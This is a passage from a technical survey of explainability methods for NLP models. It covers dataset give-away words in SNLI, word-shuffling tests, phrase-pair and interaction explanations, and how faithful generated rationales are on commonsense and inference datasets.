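If a word occurs in 400 hypotheses and 240 of them (60%) are contradictions, the numerator is 0.600 − 0.333 = 0.267 and the denominator is √(0.222 / 400) = 0.0236, so z ≈ 11.3. If the word occurred in only 20 hypotheses and 12 were contradictions, also 60%, z would be about 2.5. Gardner and colleagues tested a vocabulary of 28,000 words at a significance level of 1% and corrected for the number of tests, which puts the threshold at roughly z = 5. The word with 400 occurrences is far above this threshold, while the 60% share for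 the word with 20 could easily be due to chance.

A very common word can fail the test with a much smaller skew toward one label. If it occurs in 40,000 hypotheses and 36% are contradictions, z is again 11.3. This is how ordinary words such as "for" and "to" became the strongest signs of a neutral pair in SNLI, and "there" the strongest sign of entailment.

Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the problem. In a simplified model with two labels, Gardner and colleagues suppose that writers start from unbiased examples and discard a fraction r of those in which a certain word appears with the "wrong" label. The other label then makes up 1/(2 − r) of the word's remaining examples. If r is one half, that share is two thirds, however many examples the writers produce. A larger dataset only makes the bias easier to detect and gives a model more opportunity to learn it.

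To see whether models learn it, the researchers took ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, trained on SNLI. They gave it single words as inputs, each once as the premise and once as the hypothesis, and averaged the probabilities. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z values with the 50 lowest. The label's average probability was higher for the first group, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. These are averages over odd inputs, as the researchers acknowledge, and the differences are too small to decide most cases by themselves. They suggest that a single word usually makes a label more likely, and that only the most extreme words determine the label.

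### Are all informative words shortcuts?

Gardner and colleagues go further, arguing that in any language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. This includes the correlation between "amazing" and positive film reviews, since the word can also be negated or used sarcastically. They accept that a system built only to sort reviews accurately may as well use that correlation.

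Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats two kinds of word as the same. Suppose reviewers generally like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. In "the pizza was amazing", changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it, so only "pizza" is a shortcut in the usual sense. "Pizza" is also the less reliable cue, since it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as an insult.

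He supports this with an artificial grammar whose sentences have a subject, a linking phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective. Neither the linking phrase nor the adjective would carry information about the sentiment on its own only if writers negated exactly half of their positive sentences and half of their negative ones. No natural collection of text is likely to be so balanced. Even in a balanced collection, each sentence's sentiment would still depend on both parts. The z test can therefore flag words that a competent reader ought to use, and words it doesn't flag can still be relevant. Deciding which flagged words are shortcuts requires knowledge of the task.

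*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly argues that words on which the label really depends are the more common kind in language tasks. Gururangan and colleagues had noticed a case of this in SNLI, where "animal" is a sign of entailment partly because a dog is an animal. Deleting all such examples would remove something that a model needs to learn.

Eisenstein seems right about datasets, but the dispute matters less for explanations. If a model labels a review positive because of "amazing", highlighting that word is a faithful explanation, whatever one calls the correlation. Whether to retrain the model is a separate decision.

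### Shuffling the words

Another diagnostic destroys information that a task supposedly requires and checks whether the answers change. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, did this with word order on six two-label tasks from GLUE, a popular collection of language tests. For each task they

1. trained three models of the BERT family,
2. kept only examples that the model classified correctly, with equal numbers for the two labels,
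3. put the words of one sentence in random order and left the rest of the input alone, and
4. averaged the accuracy over ten shuffles and the three models.

Accuracy starts at 100% because of the selection. If a task requires word order, accuracy should fall to 50%, the level of guessing. A repeat of the experiment used a gentler change, swapping two nouns, which keeps the sentence grammatical but often changes its meaning.

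| Question the model answers | Accuracy after shuffling | Accuracy after swapping two nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Is this sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Does the premise entail the hypothesis? | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| Are these two Quora questions duplicates? | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| Do these two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| Is this film review positive? | 84.0% | 97.8% |
| Does this text answer the question? | 89.4% | 94.3% |

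Only the grammar task depended on word order as much as expected. In one example from the last task, the text says that a man named Phillips managed the Apollo programme from 1964. With 99% confidence, a model classified this text as an answer to "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?"

Shuffling the words also barely changed the highlights. Pham and colleagues computed LIME scores, which range from −1 to 1, before and after shuffling. The average importance of a word changed by 0.036 on the grammar task and 0.019 on entailment, but by only about 0.008 on the other four tasks.

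Some of these decisions rest on more than a single word. Decisions about film reviews often did rest on one word, since the polarity of the highest-scoring word predicted at least 60% of the labels. For the question-and-text task, the researchers found 15 attention heads that linked similar words in the two texts, such as "manage" and "managed". Switching off these heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. That model was still comparing the two texts, though crudely, and highlighting "manage" alone would leave out the match.

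An unchanged answer is not always a fault either. Pham and colleagues point out that people can often work out what a shuffled sentence was meant to say, and a model that does the same would also keep its answer. They still think a model that understood language would reject the sentence or fall back to guessing. Noun swaps are better evidence than shuffling, because the new sentence has a clear meaning of its own.

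### Tests on newer models

Most of these experiments used small models trained on a single dataset. Large language models usually answer from a prompt, without such training, so they have less opportunity to learn one dataset's patterns. However, when they write the data, they introduce patterns of their own.

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write hypotheses from the instructions given to SNLI's crowd workers. They then trained a BERT classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% on the human-written hypotheses. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurred more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's training set, and 92% of the hypotheses with "swimming" were contradictions. A very simple classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% on each of the three datasets. The researchers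 agreed with 94.3% of the GPT-4 labels they sampled, so checking labels by hand won't reveal these give-away words. A model trained on such data could answer from even fewer words than one trained on SNLI. All three generators date from 2023, and newer ones may produce different patterns.

Careful dataset design can apparently help avoid give-aways. *SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces inference questions about Southeast Asian culture and tests two 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. The models had F1 scores of 77 to 88 when given both sentences and 21 to 29 when given only the hypothesis, below the 33.3 expected from guessing. The paper takes the low hypothesis-only scores as evidence that the dataset has no simple give-aways, which may be too generous. A model that gave every hypothesis the same label would have an average F1 of about 17 over three labels, so a very low score can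 mean that a model mostly gave one answer. A classifier trained to look for cues would be a harder test.

The multiple-choice equivalent of removing the premise is to show a model the answer options without the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) ran this test on 12 models that write out their reasoning and examined what they wrote. In one case a model succeeded by choosing the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen, but failed after the researchers changed the options to include a gas stove. In other cases the written reasoning recalled relevant facts or eliminated options, which is closer to legitimate problem-solving. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in such tests, also has the model guess the missing question and uses a second prompt to check the guess against the real one. A correct guess suggests that the model reconstructed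 the problem, while a correct answer with a wrong guess points to a cue in the options. Either way, the evidence is what the model wrote, which may leave out a cue it used.

Results on word order are mixed. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) scrambled fixed expressions that have only one conventional order. Models often explained the meaning correctly but failed to restore the order, which is consistent with the idea that they can infer much of the meaning from the words alone. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) scrambled the reasoning that precedes an answer instead of the question. With every word of the reasoning out of place, DeepSeek-V3.1 still answered 89.7% of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition correctly, far more than with no reasoning. But the scrambled text may still have contained the final number, so this result is weak evidence about how the model would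 handle a scrambled question.

Swapping names or numbers is the opposite kind of test from shuffling. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes sensitivity tests, in which a small change should alter the answer, from invariance tests, in which it should not. Changing a name in a school mathematics problem does not affect the solution, and changing the numbers alters the result but not the method. A model that solves the original problem but fails the variant may have relied on having seen the original before.

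GSM-Symbolic, from 2024, is the best-known test of this kind. *Reason from Future* (2025) describes a basic version that replaces names and quantities in school problems, and harder versions that add one or two conditions. The added conditions make a problem longer and harder, so a fall in accuracy on those versions is not a sign of a shortcut. For the basic version, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) found a statistically significant effect in only 40% of the models it tested. Nine models from Google's Gemma family all did worse on the variants, by 0.2 to 8.2 percentage points, but none of these differences was significant after correction for the number of tests.

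*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 original problems and increased the size of each change in steps. Stronger models largely handled changes in format and wording, and only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the researchers added distracting text. Earlier work had reported accuracy losses of over 30% from reordering a problem's premises. Stronger models seem to have become less sensitive to irrelevant changes, so explanations of a particular model's decisions should rely on tests of that model rather than on older results.

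### Does training on human reasons help?

One remedy for a model that answers from cue words is to change how much each training example counts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to SNLI examples that are easy for a hypothesis-only model. Without this step, accuracy on SNLI fell by 0.2 percentage points. That small difference is weak evidence about whether the model stopped using cues, because using them improves scores on the ordinary test set.

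A more appealing idea is to show the model why each label is right. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) trained six models to give a label and then a human-written rationale, and compared them with versions that gave only the label. For inference pairs, it used between 1,000 and 100,000 training examples. It tested the models on several sets designed to expose shortcuts, including 333 SNLI examples in which words with a high z value point to the wrong label.

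Rationales helped some models when data was scarce. With 1,000 examples, they raised accuracy on those 333 pairs by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-2 medium and 1.4 for BART-base, another small language model. With 100,000 examples, rationales lowered BART-base's accuracy by 2.8 points, or about nine of the 333 pairs. The effects are modest and vary between models and tests, but with plenty of data, rationales hurt accuracy more often than they helped.

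The content of the rationales mattered. With 1,000 examples, matching rationales improved a larger version of BART by 2.0 points on the same pairs, while rationales shuffled between examples made it 2.5 points worse. On commonsense questions, the same model improved when trained on reasons why the right answer was right and got worse when trained on reasons why the other answers were wrong.

All six models have fewer than 800 million parameters. Within a family, the larger ones generally gained more from rationales, so the harm may not occur in models of current size. But BART-base shows that a model can become more dependent on give-away words while learning to write a human-sounding reason after every label.

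## Comparing two texts: when pairs of phrases decide

Give-away words explain some decisions on SNLI, but models must have used the premise for many others. Fact-checking also requires comparing two texts, a claim and its evidence. A highlight can explain such a decision only if it shows which parts of the two texts the model used together, and a list of word scores can't show that.

### The same highlight for three different models

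Take the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "The dogs are sleeping". Let v be the probability that a model gives to "contradiction" when we leave both, one or neither of the words "running" and "sleeping" in place and blank out the rest of the pair. The interaction between the two words is

interaction = v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither)

Here v(first) is the probability with only "running" present, and v(second) is the probability with only "sleeping" present. If each word contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present, the terms cancel and the interaction is 0. The table gives invented probabilities for three models.

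| | Model that needs both words | Model that adds them up | Model that needs either word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "running" only | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| "sleeping" only | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Both words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the model that needs both words, the first word added contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.5. In the model that adds them up, each contributes 0.25. In the model that needs only one of them, the first contributes 0.5 and the second nothing. The Shapley value averages each word's contributions over the two orders, which gives 0.25 in all three models, so a highlight would look the same for all of them, as with "not good". However, removing "running" from the premise lowers the first model's output to 0.5 and the second's to 0.75, while the third's stays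 at 1.

Leave-one-out scores do distinguish these three models, since each word scores 0.5, 0.25 and 0 respectively. But each word would also score 0.5 in a model that starts at 0 and adds 0.5 per word, which has no interaction. Every additive explanation has this limit, however accurate its scores are. For two words, it summarizes four outputs with a starting value and two scores. For 20 words, it summarizes over a million possible outputs with 21 numbers, and it can reproduce them all only if every interaction is zero.

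An interaction also depends on the scale of the output. Many classifiers add up evidence as log-odds and then convert the total to a probability. Suppose the log-odds start at 0 and each of two words adds 2. The probability is 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both. The interaction is therefore −0.28 on the probability scale but 0 on the log-odds scale. It is negative only because a probability can't exceed 1, so an explanation should state the scale of any interaction it includes.

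### Estimating interactions

A 14-word premise and an 8-word hypothesis together contain 231 pairs of words, 112 of which have one word from each sentence. *How Does This Interaction Affect Me?* (2020) introduced Archipelago, a method that calculates the interaction for every pair twice, once with all the other words in place and once with all of them blank. It averages the squares of the two results to find the strongest pairs, merges those that overlap into groups, and scores each group as a whole. This takes about 500 runs of the model for 22 words. An input of 327 words, the average length of the fact-checking inputs in the ERASER benchmark, has 53,301 pairs and requires over 107,000 runs. It also has 5.8 million groups of three words, which a search by pairs doesn't test directly.

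*Explaining Explanations* (2021) introduced Integrated Hessians, which uses the model's internal gradients instead of deletions. As Ray Choudhury and colleagues describe it, the method applies integrated gradients to itself. The first pass gives each word a score, and the second measures how much of that score comes from each of the other words. For the "not good" formula in the section on film reviews, 2g − 0.5n − 3.5gn, the first pass gives "good" a score of 2g − 1.75gn, and the second attributes −0.875 of it to "not". Starting with "not" likewise attributes −0.875 to "good". The two add up to −1.75, half of the −3.5 in the formula, because the other half stays in the words' own scores. Interaction scores from different methods are therefore not interchangeable. The calculation is also slow, since 50 steps for each pass require second-order gradients at 2,500 points.

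For long inputs, Kang and colleagues' SPEX relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few of the possible combinations have a noticeable effect. It runs the model on masked copies of the input, chosen so that each output reflects many combinations. It then uses techniques from error-correcting codes to identify the few combinations that could have produced the outputs. ProxySPEX, the follow-up by Butler and colleagues, fits decision trees to the outputs and extracts the interactions from them. This works well when strong combinations contain smaller strong ones, as they usually did in the experiments on film reviews. Both methods save computation by assuming a structure, so they can miss interactions when a model's decision depends on many weak combinations.

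A simpler way to save computation is to use larger units. Dividing the 22 words into six phrases reduces the number of possible subsets from 4,194,304 to 64, few enough to try them all. However, the results then don't show how individual words within a phrase affect the decision.

Larger units can also be easier to read. In an example from Sun's thesis, a claim places the Rodney King riots in the most populous county in the USA. The most important single words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", which explain little. Word pairs might include "USA" with "California", which at least shows a link between the texts. Phrase pairs might match "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County", and only these pairs show a reader what the model would have to compare.

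The best unit is therefore the smallest one that keeps the relevant meaning. A whole sentence of evidence would add irrelevant details, while "county" alone would omit the condition that it is the most populous.

### Which phrases people compare

To study these comparisons, Ray Choudhury and colleagues built SpanEx, a dataset of 7,071 examples in which people linked phrases across two texts. It contains 3,865 sentence pairs from SNLI and 3,206 claims with evidence from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that uses Wikipedia. For each example, three professional annotators linked the longest phrases that were clearly related, such as "two women" and "two men", and then any smaller ones inside them, such as "women" and "men".

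| Relation between the texts | Example | Label it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "two young children" / "two kids" | Entailment |
| Second text is more general | "French dinner" / "dinner" | Entailment |
| Second text is more specific | "a couple" / "two married people" | Neutral |
| Opposite meaning | "one tan girl" / "a boy" | Contradiction |
| Phrase in the second text has no counterpart | nothing / "to support her family" | Neutral |

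The last example is from the SNLI caption about the woman selling bamboo sticks. An ordinary highlight can mark "to support her family", but it can't show that the premise's lack of any such phrase is what matters. In SpanEx, software added these unmatched phrases and the words that occur in both texts after the annotators had finished.

These relations almost give a procedure for finding the label. If any two phrases are opposites, the label is contradiction. Otherwise, it is neutral if the second text has a phrase that is more specific or has no counterpart, and entailment if every phrase has support. A model could first classify pairs of phrases and then apply these rules. The classified pairs would faithfully explain the final step, because they alone would determine the label, but the classification of each pair would still need an explanation.

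The procedure fails on negated sentences. "No workers joined for a dinner" entails "No workers joined for a French dinner", even though the second sentence is more specific. A model that applied the rules without checking for "no" would wrongly label this pair neutral, and its matched phrases would accurately explain how it reached that answer.

SpanEx records how people justify a label, which may differ from how they find it. The annotators saw the correct label before they began and could mark opposites only in contradictions. They also often disagreed about the exact phrases. For the longer phrases in SNLI, all three annotators marked the same pair in only 24% of cases. If a match requires only one shared word on each side, the figure rises to 65%, so much of the disagreement was about where a phrase begins and ends. For the shorter phrases, agreement is only 20% even by this looser count,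 and Ray Choudhury and colleagues think the annotators were often giving complementary reasons. A model's phrase pairs may therefore be good even if they differ from one person's.

### Do models use the same pairs?

Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested six models of the BERT family by removing the linked phrases and measuring the fall in confidence, divided by the number of tokens removed. They compared the human pairs with two baselines. The first used a random phrase from each text, and the second replaced one phrase in a human pair with a random phrase. If a model relied only on the word "sleeping", removing "sleeping" and a random phrase would lower its confidence as much as removing "sleeping" and "running".

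For short phrases, the pairs most relevant to the label always had more effect than random phrases, and more than half-random pairs in every group except entailment in SNLI. Opposites mattered most for contradictions, and more specific phrases mattered most for neutral examples. Pairs marked by all three annotators also tended to have more effect than pairs marked by only one. The results were worse for longer phrases, especially in FEVER, where the baselines usually did better than the human pairs. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suspect that the longer phrases contained too many irrelevant words.

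Two of the six models, both versions of BERT that distinguish capital letters, were less accurate on the annotated FEVER examples. Their F1 scores were 86.2 and 87.2 on the full test set but 68.9 and 46.8 on these examples. They also relied least on the relevant pairs when the evidence refuted a claim or was insufficient. This fits the idea that accurate models use the same pairs as people, but two models are too few to establish it.

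The researchers conclude that the models' decisions resemble human ones. The tests show that both phrases often matter, which is evidence against a one-word shortcut, but they don't show that the models compare the phrases. Removing both words causes a drop of 0.5 in all three models in the first table, including the one that only adds. That model would even beat the half-random baseline, because removing just one of its words causes a drop of 0.25. The model that needs both words would only equal the baseline, since removing either word causes the same 0.5 drop as removing both. To detect a comparison, researchers would also have to remove each phrase separately and calculate the interaction.

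### Extracting phrase pairs from a model

Human annotations exist for only a few datasets, so Ray Choudhury and colleagues also developed a way to extract phrase pairs from the model itself. It has four steps:

1. Choose the attention head in the last layer that contributes most to the predicted label.
2. Draw a network in which each token is a point, and connect tokens from different texts with lines weighted by that head's attention.
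3. Use the Louvain algorithm, which finds communities in social networks, to divide the tokens into groups with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them.
4. Join neighbouring tokens in each group into phrases, pair the phrases across the two texts, and rank each pair by the total weight of its connections.

This avoids trying all possible pairs of phrases, which far outnumber pairs of words. But the phrases can begin or end in awkward places, and the method doesn't identify the relation between them. For example, it might connect "running" with "sleeping" without indicating whether the model treats them as opposites.

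The extracted pairs had mixed results, which Ray Choudhury and colleagues call "modest success". When the models saw only the top three pairs, they kept their accuracy much better than with either random baseline and lost slightly less confidence. When the researchers removed the top three pairs instead, confidence fell much less than it did for the baselines. The pairs were often enough to support the label, but the models usually had other support when the pairs were removed.

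### Words, word pairs or phrase pairs?

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) directly compared single words, word pairs and phrase pairs in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. They tested BERT and BART on SNLI and FEVER, with scores based on Shapley values, attention or integrated gradients, which gives 12 comparisons for each property.

Three phrase pairs may contain ten words, so comparing them with three single words would be unfair. The researchers therefore counted the distinct words in the top three phrase pairs and selected enough single words or word pairs to match that number. To measure faithfulness, they counted how often the predicted label changed rather than how far confidence fell.

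| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Single words best in 7 of 12 comparisons, word pairs in 5 |
| Sufficiency | Phrase pairs best in 7 of 12, single words in 3 |
| Simulatability | Phrase pairs best in 9 of 12 |
| Concentration of scores on a few items | Phrase pairs and single words similar, word pairs worse |

Phrase pairs did best on most properties but never on comprehensiveness. Sun and colleagues attribute both results to the extra words in a phrase. For example, "through a field" includes "through" and "a", and removing those words barely changes the prediction. A method that picks the same number of single words can remove only the highest-scoring ones. But when only the highlighted text remains, the model can use a whole phrase more easily than scattered words.

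In the simulatability test, the observer was another model of the same type, trained to predict the first model's outputs. Marking phrase pairs in the observer's input raised its F1 score by up to 7.9 points compared with an observer that received no explanations. But a trained model can learn from patterns in the marks that a person would never notice, so the gain may not carry over to human readers.

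Sun and colleagues also report that phrase pairs and word pairs agree better with human annotations than single words do, but the random baselines make this result less impressive. When the test checks only which words an explanation contains, phrase pairs beat random selections in 7 of the 12 comparisons, word pairs in 8 and single words in 2. Phrase pairs have a clearer advantage when the test also checks which phrases belong together. For BERT on SNLI with attention scores, their average precision on this test was 57.4%, compared with 33.8% for random pairs. On the words-only test, the figures were 78.3% and 77.0%.

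These "interactive" explanations don't necessarily measure interactions in the strict sense. In the version based on Shapley values, Sun and colleagues score each word using only the sets of words that contain the other, then average the two scores. For the three models in the first table, their formula gives 0.25 for the model that needs both words, 0 for the model that needs either, and 0.125 for the model that simply adds, although the interaction in that last model is 0. Attention weights don't separate joint effects from individual ones either. The comparison therefore shows that presenting related phrases together can help, but not whether the models combined them.

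### Why another table puts phrase pairs first

A table in Sun's thesis seems to contradict the result on comprehensiveness. With Google's language model T5 on SNLI examples, phrase pairs scored 4.819 and single words scored 3.809. The random baselines may explain this discrepancy.

| Format | Comprehensiveness | Random selection of the same length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 3.809 | 2.559 | 1.250 |
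| Word pairs | 4.730 | 3.877 | 0.853 |
| Phrase pairs | 4.819 | 4.193 | 0.626 |

This test compared each format with a random baseline that had the same number of words, but the thesis doesn't describe matching word counts between formats. Removing random phrase pairs had much more effect than removing random single words, presumably because it removed more text. Single words beat their baseline by the largest margin, which agrees with the earlier comparison. Subtracting the baseline effect is only a rough correction, since removing twice as many words doesn't necessarily have twice the effect.

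The experiments also differ in that the thesis tested a single model and took its scores only from attention, which could explain some of the difference in results. On sufficiency, where lower is better, the experiments agree without any correction. In the thesis, phrase pairs scored 1.003, random pairs scored 2.615, and both other formats scored above 4.8.

### Using highlights to write better sentences

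A phrase pair leaves the reader to work out how the phrases are related. A sentence such as "The woman cannot be giving a sign and asleep at the same time" states the relation, but it may have nothing to do with the model's decision. In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried to combine the two formats in a system called G-TEx. They first trained a model to predict labels and extracted the words, word pairs or phrase pairs that were most important to its predictions. They then linked these into a network of tokens and gave a second model a layer that passes information along the links. Finally, they trained the second model to write a label followed by a free-text rationale.

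The word-insertion test for rationales inserted adjectives to make 16 altered copies of each example. The table gives the percentage of all examples in which at least one rationale did not mention an inserted adjective that had changed the label, averaged over five training runs. The two datasets are e-SNLI, which adds human rationales to SNLI, and ComVE, in which a model has to pick the statement that goes against common sense.

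| Guidance for the rationale | e-SNLI, T5 | e-SNLI, BART | ComVE, T5 | ComVE, BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 22.5 | 69.0 | 70.5 |
| Single words | 11.1 | 14.8 | 57.5 | 58.3 |
| Word pairs | 11.0 | 15.7 | 76.9 | 68.1 |
| Phrase pairs | 10.1 | 14.6 | 76.4 | 63.8 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that pairs work better when a task involves comparing parts of the input, as in e-SNLI, and single words work better otherwise. The e-SNLI results only weakly support the first half of this claim. All three kinds of guidance helped, but they differed by at most about one percentage point, while results varied by one to two points between training runs.

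On ComVE, single words clearly lead in the table, and both kinds of pairs made T5 perform worse than no guidance. This doesn't show that the task involves no comparison, because the method could never connect the two statements with each other, which is the comparison that matters. It only forms pairs across the two parts of the input, and the researchers treated the question, "Which statement of the two is against common sense?", as the first part and both statements together as the second. The method could connect "sense" in the question with a word in a statement, but the question is the same in every example, so it can't help to distinguish one from another.

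Part of the improvement on ComVE came from inserted adjectives changing T5's label less often. Among examples where the label did change, the share with an unfaithful rationale fell only from 92.4% to 90.5% with single words. Dividing the overall figures by these shares suggests that the proportion of examples with a changed label fell from about 75% to 64%. On e-SNLI, the corresponding share of unfaithful rationales fell from 47.7% to 33.3% with phrase pairs, which is better evidence that the rationales themselves improved.

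On a third dataset of commonsense questions, the BART rationales failed the test in every case, with or without guidance. Highlights don't reliably make a model's rationales faithful, so anyone using such a system would have to test it on their own task.

### Explaining why a model is unsure

Fact-checkers often have several pieces of evidence that don't agree. They can see from a label such as "supported" with 55% confidence that there is a problem, but not where it is. Sun's thesis describes CLUE, which uses phrase pairs to explain this uncertainty. It finds phrases that agree or conflict across the claim and the evidence, and steers the model to refer to them in a free-text rationale. Unlike G-TEx, it does this while the model is writing and needs no further training.

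Suppose a model is checking the claim that a bridge opened in 1932. One source says it opened in March 1932, and another says the first traffic crossed in 1934. A useful rationale would be "The first source gives the same year as the claim, but the second suggests that the bridge was not in use until 1934." Highlighting all three dates would show the fact-checker where to look, but not which source lowered the model's confidence in the claim.

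Testing such a rationale requires a different measure, because an added word can make a model less certain without changing its answer. Sun uses entropy, which measures how evenly a model divides its probability among the possible answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", the entropy is 0.39. With probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, it rises to 0.94, although "supported" is still the most likely answer. The entropy-based test checks whether the rationale reflects changes to the input that make the model more or less certain, including those that a test based only on changed labels would miss.

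According to the thesis, CLUE's rationales were more faithful by this measure, and people generally found them less repetitive and more helpful. The measure has the same weakness as other tests of rationales, because a rationale might mention an influential phrase but misdescribe its role. In the bridge example, the phrase pair could correctly identify 1932 and 1934 as the source of the uncertainty. But the statement that the bridge was not in use until 1934 would still be the model's reading of the second source, and the fact-checker would have to compare it with the original text.

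## Commonsense questions: when the reason is not in the input

Unlike claims in fact-checking, many everyday questions have no source to check an answer against. In the hamburger question from the opening section, the common knowledge that meals with friends are usually enjoyable connects "friends" with the answer "have fun". A free-text rationale can state this knowledge, but a highlight can't because it only marks words in the input.

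A model could choose "have fun" without using any knowledge of hamburgers or friendship, because it is the only option that fits grammatically after "trying to". The others are "tasty" and "indigestion". If the model chose it for that reason, highlighting "trying to" and "have fun" would be a faithful explanation. The annotator's rationale, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", would be true and helpful but would not explain the model's decision.

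### Where the human rationales come from

In most of the experiments below, models learned to write rationales by imitating human annotators, so the annotators' habits matter. e-SNLI (2018) is one of three datasets in common use. Its annotators were told to write rationales that make sense without the sentence pair, and they often used set phrasings. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a list of templates such as "X is the same as Y" covers 97.4% of the rationales in the training set.

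CoS-E (2019) and ECQA (2021) both explain the answers to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. CoS-E v1.0 has three options per question, and v1.11 has five. ECQA uses the five-option questions, but its annotators had to give reasons for the right answer and against each of the others.

One question is what you are waiting alongside in a reception area, and the answer is "people". The CoS-E rationale just joins the question to the answer: "People waiting alongside with when you're in a reception area". The ECQA rationale adds that nobody can wait along with a motel, a hotel, a chair or a hospital.

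In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues sorted all 1,221 rationales in the CoS-E v1.11 development set by whether they add background knowledge and whether they give away the answer.

| | Gives away the answer | Doesn't give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background knowledge | 6.72% | 4.83% |
| Adds none | 44.80% | 43.65% |

Most of the rationales (88%) add no background knowledge. For example, the whole rationale for why someone would like a large house is "This word is most relevant". A more useful rationale, for a question about a punctured basketball, is "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it", which adds knowledge without naming the answer, "full of air".

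ECQA is much better in this respect. For 120 questions, raters found background knowledge in 85.8% of the ECQA rationales and 30.0% of the CoS-E ones. They also judged that 83.3% of the ECQA rationales gave away the answer, compared with 43.3% for CoS-E. The raters often disagreed about this, but a second test supports their judgments. People who saw only a rationale and the options picked the right answer for 78% of ECQA rationales and 43% of CoS-E ones.

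A rationale that gives away the answer does no harm to a reader who already knows it, but it is a problem for researchers who judge rationales by how well they predict the answer, because "the answer is people" would get full marks even though it explains nothing.

### Which comes first, the answer or the reason?

A system can produce the answer y and the rationale z for a question x in three ways, which Sun writes as follows in her thesis:

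- Rationale first: z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | x, z)
- Answer first: y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)
- Both together: (z, y) ~ p(z, y | x)

The symbol ~ means that the system draws its output from the given probabilities. "Both together" isn't really a third order, since by the rules of probability p(z, y | x) = p(y | x) × p(z | x, y), and a language model still has to write one of the two first. A joint model differs in that the same network learns both tasks.

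Rationale-first systems can use two separate models in sequence. In the strictest version, the second model receives the rationale and the answer options but not the question, much as Lei and colleagues' encoder received only the selected words of a beer review. All of the second model's information about the question then comes from text that people can read. But the first model isn't given the answer it has to justify, so it must choose one itself, and the rationale doesn't explain how it chooses.

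### Pipelines against joint models

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared the two designs in 2021 with T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter model. Their joint model wrote the answer first and then the rationale. To judge the rationales, they trained a separate classifier to pick the right answer from a human rationale and the options, without the question. They then gave this classifier rationales from the joint model and from the first half of the pipeline. The last column of the table is for another classifier, which received both the question and the human rationale.

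| Dataset | Human rationale | Joint model's rationale | Pipeline's rationale | Human rationale and question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67% | 90.52% | 89.11% | 98.72% |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 84.84% | 62.00% | 53.47% | 90.42% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 68.63% | 53.15% | 45.45% | 80.84% |

The joint model's rationales pointed to the right answer more often than the pipeline's on all three datasets. The gap is small on e-SNLI, which has about 549,000 training examples, compared with 7,610 in CoS-E v1.0. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the additional examples helped the pipeline learn what goes with each label.

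Adding the question to the human rationale raised accuracy by 1.05 points on e-SNLI, 5.58 on CoS-E v1.0 and 12.21 on v1.11. The strict pipeline relies on the rationale being enough by itself, but for commonsense questions it often isn't, because people write reasons for readers who have the question in front of them. Even in e-SNLI, the rationale "A woman is not a person" could go with a contradiction or an entailment, depending on the sentence pair.

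Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that pipelines suit these tasks poorly. The evidence on sufficiency supports this better than the comparison of 62.00% with 53.47% does. For the hamburger question, the joint model wrote "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". The classifier can recover the answer from this sentence even though it contains no reason. A joint model can easily repeat its answer in the explanation because it writes the answer first, whereas a pipeline writes the explanation before it has an answer.

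Neither kind of generated rationale helped a classifier that also received the question. Human rationales raised accuracy on CoS-E v1.0 by 21.26 points over a classifier given only the question, while the joint model's rationales lowered it by 6.21 points and the pipeline's by 12.11. The classifier had learned to rely on rationales by training on human ones, so poor rationales led it to wrong answers.

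### Measuring what a rationale adds

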